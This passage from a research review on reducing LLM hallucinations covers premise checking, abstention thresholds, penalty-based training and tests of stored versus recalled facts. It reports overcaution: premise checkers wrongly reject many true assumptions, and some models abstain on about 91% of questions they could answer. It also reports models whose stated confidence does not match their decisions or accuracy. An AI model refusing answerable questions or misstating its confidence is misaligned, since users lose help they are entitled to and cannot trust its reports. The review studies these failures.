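| Llama-3-8B, no passages | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
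| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages, with reasoning | 98% | 22% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |

A checker that called every assumption false would score 100% in the "false rejected" columns and 0% in the others, and several of these results are close to that. A checker is also more likely to wrongly reject a question that contains several assumptions. If it accepts 76% of true assumptions and its errors are independent, it will pass a question with three true assumptions only 44% of the time (0.76³).

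Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't verify. The prompt may have encouraged this by allowing only "true" or "false" as a verdict. One Cancer-Myth question mentions that the asker's nephew has a rare eye cancer, which no public source could confirm. A checker with a third option, "unverified", could let such details through and correct only assumptions that the evidence contradicts.

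The scoring also favours direct answering. On ordinary questions, it penalises needless objections but not factual errors, so a reply that confidently gives the wrong date can still score 5. The results are good evidence that premise checkers object too often, but they don't show that direct answers are more accurate.

### When checking pays

Suppose a share f of the questions a system receives have false premises. Compared with answering directly, checking gains an average of g points on those questions and loses l points on the rest. It raises the overall score when f × g is greater than (1 − f) × l, or

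f > l ÷ (g + l)

For Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, extracting and verifying each premise gains about 1.1 points on questions with false premises and loses about 1.1 on ordinary questions, so it helps overall only if at least half of the questions have false premises. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question gains 0.8 and loses 0.1, which lowers that threshold to about 12%. In the WildChat sample, a similar share of questions (13%) had false premises, but the sample had only 100 questions, so the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where people often lack the background knowledge to ask accurate questions.

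The calculation treats a point lost on either kind of question as equally bad, but in medicine, accepting a dangerous myth may do far more harm than raising an unnecessary objection. When 13% of questions have false premises, extracting and verifying premises would break even if a point lost on one of those questions mattered about seven times as much as a point lost on an ordinary question. A cancer information service might accept that tradeoff, but a general chatbot probably should not.

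Checking also helps little when the model already corrects most false premises. On real search queries, with all the available passages supplied, Gemini 3 Flash earned full marks on 85% of false premises when it answered directly and 88% when it extracted and verified the premises. Its share of full marks on ordinary questions fell from 99% to 93%. The harm was much smaller than on Cancer-Myth, but checking brought almost no gain to offset it.

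Premise checking is most useful when false premises are common and harmful, the model often misses them, and the checker can find reliable evidence. Developers can test the last two conditions by running the checker on a mix of ordinary questions and questions with false premises before deploying it.

### Asking the user

Checking facts can't resolve an ambiguous question, because only the user knows what they meant. Asking a clarifying question is also more helpful to the user than declining to answer, since they can still get an answer by adding a few words.

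Recent evidence suggests that models often fail to notice when they need to ask for more information. In AbstentionBench, models almost never abstained on medical questions from MediQ after Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all the information about the patient. The multiple-choice format may push a model towards picking an answer, but the model that Machcha and colleagues tested also rarely abstained when it should have, even with an explicit option to abstain.

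Post-training may be part of the reason. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, from successive stages of its post-training. Abstention generally improved through the early stages for most kinds of question, but it got worse for questions with missing context. They suggest that the training examples included too few such questions.

A model that notices a problem must also identify it correctly to ask a useful question. If it misidentifies the flaw, as many models did in RefusalBench, it will ask for the wrong detail.

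AbstentionBench doesn't show how much clarifying questions help, because it gives "Which country do you mean?" the same credit as "I can't say" and never supplies the missing detail. A fuller test would let a simulated user reply, then compare the final answers with those from a model that had to guess. It would also count how often the model asked for clarification when the question was already clear.

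Sometimes a model can avoid the extra exchange by giving a conditional answer. It could tell the dog's owner that 5 mg per kilogram means 50 mg for a 10 kg dog, and ask for the actual weight. For the Atchison County question, it could name both states and distinguish the two counties. This works when the question has only a few readings and the model knows the answer to each. "Tell me about Tesla" has too many, so it's better to ask which one the user means.

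## The case that training, not the prompt, decides when a model guesses

Many of the methods described so far rely on an instruction, such as to abstain below a certain confidence. Sceptics argue that an instruction cannot undo the habit of answering that a model learns in training. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, often with a reward of 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Over thousands of training steps, this reward favours guessing in the same way as accuracy benchmarks do. If the sceptics are right, reducing hallucinations is mainly a job for the companies that train models, and careful prompting achieves little.

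### Eleven models and a 100-point penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They used 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical questions from MedQA and 448 science questions from GPQA. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its expected reward and set out the scoring, which was 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for replying "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error.

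With a 100-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty. On MedQA, none of the 11 models abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that was wrong 6% of the time would average about −5 points per question (0.94 − 0.06 × 100), compared with 0 if it always abstained.

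GPQA was an exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of its questions with no stated penalty and on 20.76% with the 100-point penalty, while DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. The models found these questions much harder, and Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that difficulty makes uncertainty more visible to a model. The penalty had some effect here, but far less than a 99% threshold requires.

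To illustrate the habit of answering, they quote DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about a problem with two salaries, where a wrong answer lost 5 points. The reasoning notes that the question omits the size of one raise and that the safest reply is "I don't know", but the model answered $99,076.92 anyway. The researchers count this as wrong, but it is exactly the total if both salaries rose by the 40% that the question gives for one of them. The answer key may therefore be wrong. With penalties this large, even a few wrong keys can make a sensible decision to answer look reckless.

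The experiment does not show why these prompts failed, because all 11 models had already finished their training and most developers do not publish the rewards they used. The researchers' own training runs, described below, are better evidence about the cause.

### Stated confidence that models do not act on

A penalty might not change whether a model answers because the model's confidence is high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by asking models to state their confidence and to either answer or abstain. Their test, RiskEval, used penalties of up to 100 points. Neither the models' confidence nor their abstention rates changed much as the penalty rose.

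The clearest results come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. With penalties of 10 points or more for a wrong answer, a model should be at least 91% sure before it answers. GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51% at these penalties, and its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode, the figures were 76% and 12%. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

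Wang and colleagues then used software to make the decision, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. This raised the scores of all ten models in their main comparison. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that is adjusted for the size of the penalty and gives 0 for always abstaining.

However, none of the ten models reached 0, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that models can detect their uncertainty but fail to act on it. On this test, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 mini reported 91% confidence, with a gap of 84 points. A model this overconfident would answer too often even if it always acted on its stated confidence. Much of the gain from the software rule probably came from abstaining more often, rather than from abstaining on the right questions.

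The researchers acknowledge that stated confidence may also differ from whatever drives the decision inside the model. Kumaran's experiments on hidden states suggest that an internal form of confidence affects whether the model abstains.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues propose a remedy called Reinforced Hesitation, which moves this scoring from the prompt to the training reward and deducts λ points for each error. They trained a separate copy of the model for each value of λ. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on the hardest competition problems in MATH, and for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The MedMCQA figures for right answers and abstentions were calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

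| Penalty in training (λ) | MATH: right | MATH: wrong | MATH: abstained | MedMCQA: right | MedMCQA: wrong | MedMCQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | – | – | over 99% |

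On MATH, a 1-point penalty nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one per 100 problems. The 10-point penalty cut errors from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the share of correct answers fell by about 26 percentage points. Between a tenth and a fifth of the answers marked wrong differed from the key only in notation.

The medical questions depend more on stored facts, and the trade-off there was much worse. A 1-point penalty removed 28 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 18 correct ones. With a 10-point penalty, the model stopped answering almost entirely. Stopping was reasonable for a model this weak, because even the λ = 5 model was right on only 87% of the questions it answered, and a 10-point penalty requires 91%.

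The abstentions were well targeted, at least at low penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the model trained without a penalty was right on 33.6% of the 154 MATH problems where the λ = 1 model usually abstained, compared with 88.5% of all the problems.

The medical experiment also provides the best evidence for the sceptical view, because it varied both the prompt and the training of the same model. Before any penalty training, the model abstained on 6.6% of the questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point and on 5.9% when it stated a penalty of 5. When copies of the model were instead trained with those penalties, they abstained on 46% and 93% of the questions. So training had a far larger effect than the prompt in this model. However, the model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers report only one wording of the penalty for it.

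#### Passing a question from model to model

Models trained with different penalties can be combined in what the researchers call a cascade. The question goes first to the λ = 10 model. If that model abstains, the question goes to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0, until one answers. On MATH, the cascade got 90.0% correct with an average of 1.58 model calls. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model did slightly better, at 91.1%, but needed about ten times as many calls.

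The full cascade does little to reduce false answers. It was wrong on 10.0% of problems, compared with 11.4% for the λ = 0 model alone, because the λ = 0 model ends up answering nearly everything the others decline. Removing that model from the cascade lowered errors to 6.9%, with 88.5% still correct. The λ = 1 model alone did about as well, with 6.3% wrong and 87.6% correct.

Asking a model again after it abstains has a similar effect. On logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but the published figures imply that its errors also rose, from about 3% to 7%.

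### One line that changed abstention, and a number that did not

The experiments so far varied the size of the penalty but offered abstention in a fixed way. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) varied both. Its main models were 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), taken from three stages of post-training for each of four open models: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The questions were short factual ones from TriviaQA and PopQA.

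The basic prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, a rule taken from Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* paper. Other prompts reworded the rule or added a line to it. The table shows how often the 12 checkpoints abstained on average when t was 0.75.

| Prompt | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Question only | 4% |
| *Nature* rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
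| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| *Nature* rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as a 3-point penalty for errors | 24% |
| Rule that awards points for saying "I don't know" | 35% |
| No threshold, just say "I don't know" if you don't know | 55% |
| *Nature* rule, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

One added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The value of t mattered much less. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 sets a stricter threshold, which should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

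With the line, the abstention rate was already 93% at t = 0.5, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model whose confidence in its answer stays the same should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Without the added line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did it on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold could itself change a model's confidence, which would explain some of the reversals.

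The models largely ignored the stated threshold even when they were told how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon also showed each checkpoint its own answer, gave it the probability that the answer was correct and a threshold, and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. When the prompt described the same choice without a real question, the average was 0.182, and Tulu 3 scored up to 0.51. Wu and colleagues had found something similar when they replaced exam questions with a plain gamble.

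These results support only part of the sceptical view. The number had no effect on the models, as the sceptics would expect. But adding a single line to the prompt made them abstain on some questions, so instructions can change whether these models guess. The abstentions were also selective. At t = 0.75, 84% of the answers the models still gave were right, compared with 47% when the prompt told them never to abstain.

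However, the checkpoints answered only about 9 of every 100 questions, so they gave roughly 8 correct answers instead of the 47 they could have given. A developer who saw only the 91% abstention rate could wrongly conclude that the checkpoints were carefully following the threshold.

### Training one model to follow any threshold

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical for a chatbot used in both pub quizzes and hospitals. An alternative is to train one model, putting a different penalty in each training prompt and rewarding the model accordingly. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the single model's abstention rate changed by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model barely responded to the stated threshold.

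He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced that earlier failure to a detail of the training method. The method, called GRPO, samples several replies to the same question and rates each by comparing it with the others:

rating of a reply = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model abstains in six of eight replies and is wrong in the other two. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. A wrong reply is rated −1.73 in both cases, although it should be rated much lower in the second. The ratings match because they are divided by the group's standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. This cancels the difference whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome. Groups with all three outcomes were rare in the team's training runs, so the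 model had almost no way to learn that the number in the prompt mattered.

They therefore removed the division. In the example, the wrong reply's rating becomes −0.75 at a threshold of 0.5 and −6.75 at 0.9. But the penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few high-threshold questions can dominate training. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because every reward for a question is multiplied by the same positive number.

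Training produced a single model that responds to the threshold in its prompt. Averaged over eight tests of maths, science and factual knowledge, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% at a threshold of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is below the 90% required by the highest threshold, but the model responded much more clearly than any of the prompted models in Moon's study. Training also left its accuracy almost unchanged when it had to answer every question.

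The method worked poorly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger of the two trained models, with 30 billion parameters, answered only 8.3% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could choose which questions to answer, its accuracy on those it answered fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 for the same base model with ordinary training. The new training made the model abstain more, so it lost fewer points, but it still scored below a model that always abstains. He and colleagues attribute its errors on such tests to missing knowledge.

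Their explanation of the earlier failure may also be incomplete. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that already omits the division, and their single model still responded only weakly. Differences in the penalties, the training data or the length of training could explain this, but nobody has tested them separately.

Two other attempts from the same autumn were less successful. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on factual questions with three thresholds. Across 12 runs, none of the changes they tested brought a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues, so a longer run might have worked.

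Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not in its training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. After training on four thresholds, the model largely answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 jumped from about 5% to 93%. The same line had a similar effect on the version trained on two thresholds. A prompt can evidently undo a habit of abstaining, even a trained one, as easily as a habit of answering.

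### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model will not apply a threshold, software can do it instead. This requires no training of the model that answers. Moon's version has four steps:

1. Tell the model never to abstain, and keep its answer hidden from the user.
2. In a new chat, show the model the question and the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Read the probability that it gives to "True".
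3. Convert this score into a realistic chance of being correct, using questions with known answers. If answers that scored 0.95 were right 70% of the time, then 0.95 becomes 70%.
4. Show the answer only if that chance is above t.

Without the third step, recalibration, the method scored worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75, because the models too often labeled their own answers true.

The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. For this comparison, the external method was recalibrated on questions from the same two datasets.

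| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered | "I abstain" line: right when answering | External threshold: answered | External threshold: right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the external threshold, coverage falls as t rises, as the method guarantees. Putting the number in the prompt did not have this effect. At t = 0.5, the external threshold gave roughly 33 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with about 6 for the prompt line. At 0.75, the difference in score between the two methods was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 neither did much better than always abstaining.

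When Moon recalibrated the method on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, it did worse at t = 0.75 than both the "I abstain" line and always abstaining. It answered 29% of the questions, and its result implies that only about half of those answers were right. The conversion from score to probability was no longer accurate. PopQA includes many questions about little-known subjects, and a score that corresponds to an 80% chance of being right on TriviaQA may correspond to only 50% on PopQA. The two datasets also differ in topic and difficulty, so Moon could not isolate the cause. When recalibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the method was too cautious but did no harm.

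Terven and colleagues found the same weakness in a more elaborate version. They trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong, instead of asking the model to judge its own answers. On TriviaQA, the selector did better than the model's own recalibrated judgement. The share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, the selector, which they had calibrated only on TriviaQA, still beat the model's own judgement but scored lower than always abstaining.

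A developer therefore needs marked answers to questions like those users will ask, but may not need many. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA questions and tested OLMo 3 on a mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA at t = 0.75, the method did worse than always abstaining with 100 marked answers but better with 200.

The model also needs more computing, since it has to write an answer and then judge it. Moon tried asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer, which avoids writing answers that the user will never see, but OLMo 3 scored lower this way at all three thresholds compared.

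### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence for the sceptical view comes from small models or from models that were already old by late 2026. Larger models seem to do better. Under the *Nature* rule at t = 0.75, where always abstaining scores 0, the final version of OLMo 2 7B scored −0.80 points per question and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.33. In the experiment that supplied the probability of being correct, Qwen3-8B scored 0.15 for following the threshold and Qwen3-14B scored 0.46. But with its own answers and the "I abstain" line, Qwen3-14B barely responded to the threshold, abstaining on 63% of questions at t = 0.5 and 66% at t = 0.9.

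The four frontier models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, but the final versions of Moon's four main models did not on a similar test. The frontier models also lost far fewer points by answering. At t = 0.75, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between −0.05 and −0.31 points per question, according to Moon's summary, while Moon's models scored between −0.36 and −2.47. The questions and graders differed slightly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that results from small open models do not reliably predict how leading models treat a stated threshold.

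None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. On AA-Omniscience, hallucination rates differ widely even though every model receives the same prompt. The difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training. This supports the sceptics' view that training decides how cautious a model is by default, but it doesn't show how much a better prompt could change that.

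### A test that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would give current frontier models several hundred closed-book questions, newly written so that none could have memorised the answers. Each model would answer every question under prompts that independently vary the threshold, from 0 to 0.95, and whether abstention is an explicit option. The testers would repeat this with several wordings chosen in advance, since picking the best wording afterwards would exaggerate the prompts' effect. They would also sample several replies to each question under each prompt, to separate real changes of decision from chance.

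The abstention rate alone would not be enough to judge the results. A model that follows a threshold t should abstain more as t rises, rarely answer a question it declined at a lower threshold, and be right on at least a share t of the questions it answers. If current models met these conditions under most wordings, the claim that prompts cannot control guessing would be false for them. If the option to abstain mattered but the value of t did not, prompts could make a model more cautious but could not control how cautious it is.

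The testers should also run an external threshold on the same models, recalibrated on separate questions of the same kind. If it gave more correct answers than the prompt for the same number of errors, the model's judgement of its own answers would contain information that the prompt did not use. If it did no better, that judgement would be the limit, and rewording the threshold in the prompt would not help.

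Only developers have the access needed to test the claim about training. A developer could take one frontier model before its final reinforcement learning and train two copies on the same questions, penalizing errors in only one of them. Both copies would answer the test questions under all the prompts. If a good prompt let the copy trained without a penalty match the other, the habit of guessing would be easy to override. Otherwise, the sceptics would be right about the models that people use. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical experiment is a small version of this comparison, but it used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and did not try prompts like the line that worked so well for Moon.

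## Is the fact missing or only not recalled?

DeepSeek-V3 may have given wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday because it never stored the date, or because it stored the date but failed to produce it. The replies look the same in both cases. A better prompt might bring out a stored date, but if the date is missing, the system has to abstain or look it up. People who favour recall prompts and people who favour abstention disagree largely about which of these errors is more common.

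Researchers cannot list the facts a model has stored by inspecting its weights, so most infer them from the model's behavior. Whether a fact seems missing or only not recalled depends heavily on which test they use.

### Testing storage and recall separately

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training text. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band.

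In the storage test, the model received the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears. It continued the text eight times and answered a question about the missing name eight times, all without reasoning. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the answers to either task were right. In the recall test, the model answered four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two asked the reverse, which band Paterson had formed. A fact counted as recalled only if the model was right more than half of the time on all four.

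The table gives shares of all facts, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others and gives the share of unrecalled facts that the model had stored.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled without reasoning | Failures on stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 34% |
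| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 87% |

The smallest model fails mostly because it has not stored the facts. The strongest models have stored nearly all of them, and most of their failures come from not recalling a stored fact.

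Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that larger models both store more facts and recall a larger share of them. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 1B recalled about 6% of its stored facts, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a larger model does not necessarily recall better. The number of recall failures did rise with model size, but this was because the larger models had more stored facts to miss.

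Rarity affects recall more than storage, at least in the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

The definitions make recall failures look more common than a user would find them. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. For the larger models without reasoning, 40% to 50% of the recall failures were on the reverse questions alone. In those cases, a user who asked for the bassist would have got the right name. The passage in the storage test may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts.

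They also compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with natural paraphrases. In 104 comparisons, neither style did significantly better. Individual questions can still succeed in one wording and fail in another, as they did for Jiang's team with BERT. But this result gives developers no reason to expect either style to improve recall in general.

### Obscure facts

Facts on Wikipedia are more likely than most to be stored in a model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, the most obscure being about computer scientists whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both such a person's field and one real piece of their work.

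Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which alone explained 91% of the variation. Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. Li's explanation is that developers can teach a skill more efficiently, but each unrelated fact takes up its own space in the weights.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern when they asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in how accurate the references were.

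Neither experiment tested separately whether the models had stored the facts, so some of these failures could be failures of recall. The better evidence that many obscure facts are missing is that newer models do no better than older ones of the same size, even though improvements in training should have helped them recall whatever they had stored.

### Three explanations of why reasoning helps

Reasoning recovered many of the stored facts that models had failed to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations, which predict different results.

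| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More varied attempts | The model tries more answers, and one happens to be right | More questions with at least one right answer, but no gain in consistency |
| Inference | The model works the answer out from related facts | Gains even on facts that the model has not stored |
| Easier recall | Reasoning brings the stored fact within reach | Gains only on stored facts, with more consistent answers |

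Suppose a model never names the venue of Oasis's first gig in eight attempts without reasoning. With reasoning, it might name the venue twice in eight attempts if reasoning only adds variety to its answers, or seven or eight times if reasoning makes the fact easier to recall.

In models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning increased both the share of questions they answered correctly at least once and the share they answered correctly almost every time. More varied answers cannot explain the second increase. These models also recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

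For Gemini 3 Pro, the second figure is based on only about 40 facts, because the model had stored nearly all the others. GPT-5-mini is a better comparison, with more than 350 unstored facts. It recovered about 19% of those and 52% of the stored ones. This gap does not rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. But most of these questions need only one fact, so easier recall is the simpler explanation. That explanation also fits Gekhman's finding that related facts in the prompt can replace most of the reasoning.

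The gain may depend on training. When the researchers prompted the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 to reason step by step, the models more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent, as the first explanation predicts. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. A developer whose model was not trained to reason may therefore gain little by prompting it to reason step by step.

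### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first found questions that a model could answer reliably, then changed the prompt and counted new errors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Each model answered every question six times, after three worked examples. The researchers classed a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, they classed about 66% of the facts as known and 30% as missing. On Natural Questions, about 32% were known and 63% missing.

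They then asked the known questions again with four kinds of prompt. One kind demanded complete accuracy, and another adopted a persona, such as a hesitant person asking for help. A third had typos and described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. The fourth resembled ordinary requests or followed common advice on writing prompts. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models.

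| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or recommended style | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Demand for truthfulness | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Typos and low expectations | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Even when told to answer truthfully, the models got 4% to 5% of the known questions from TriviaQA wrong, and 8% to 12% of those from Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with a truthful prompt it named the Arctic fox. Some of the errors may have arisen because the new prompts contained one worked example instead of three. Still, telling the models to be truthful worked no better than an ordinary prompt, much as the persona studies found for expert roles.

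Simhi and colleagues checked their two groups by shifting the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on facts classed as missing. The difference supports the distinction, though the corrections in the second group suggest that a few of the "missing" facts were stored after all.

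### What confident errors mean for screening

Screening by confidence relies on models being less certain when they are wrong. Simhi and colleagues tested this using errors that models made on questions they knew the answers to. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

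A confidence screen would miss between 9% and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure, because their certainty was above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off would catch some of them, but it would also block more correct answers. In the chat version of Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more, whereas a fifth of the original model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more.

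Rewording the question may not help much either, because the model tended to make confident errors on the same questions under different prompts. Of the methods tested, probing caught the most of these errors and prompting the model to reflect caught the fewest.

These errors are a small part of the total. Under truthful instructions, Llama-3.1-8B got about 3.5% of all TriviaQA questions wrong despite having answered them correctly six times, compared with 30.6% that it had never answered correctly. Errors on known facts are therefore only about a tenth of its errors, and confident errors on known facts are perhaps 1% to 4%. Confidence can still be a useful screen, but a high-confidence answer can be wrong even when the model has answered the question correctly before.

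### Supplying the start of the answer

Another test gives the model the first token of the correct answer and lets it finish. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 open models on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. In all but the three weakest models, supplying the first token corrected 40% to 50% of the errors.

The token is also a clue, just as someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". The researchers therefore compared the correct token with a wrong one of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely. If the correct token were only a clue, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So some of these facts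 were probably stored, but the 40% to 50% figure overstates how many.

Finding the right start without the answer key is harder. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and kept the continuation it scored highest. This helped little because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong answer.

*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure with single words. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. It still picked the right word from a list, and it produced the word in 20 out of 20 attempts when given the first letter, "u". The researchers also let models answer either that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they did not know it. These answers did not distinguish words that the models could recognise from words that they could not, so asking a model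 is not enough to find out whether it lacks a word or only failed to recall it.

### How the definition changes the verdict

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The rest could count a hesitant answer, or even "I don't know", as a hallucination. About one paper in nine concluded that models needed outside knowledge without first testing whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would fix the error.

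To show why this matters, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings. They sorted wrong replies into three groups:

- Semantic illusion: at least one of these variations produced the right answer.
- Confabulation: none did, and the model never expressed doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty: none did, but the model expressed doubt at least once.

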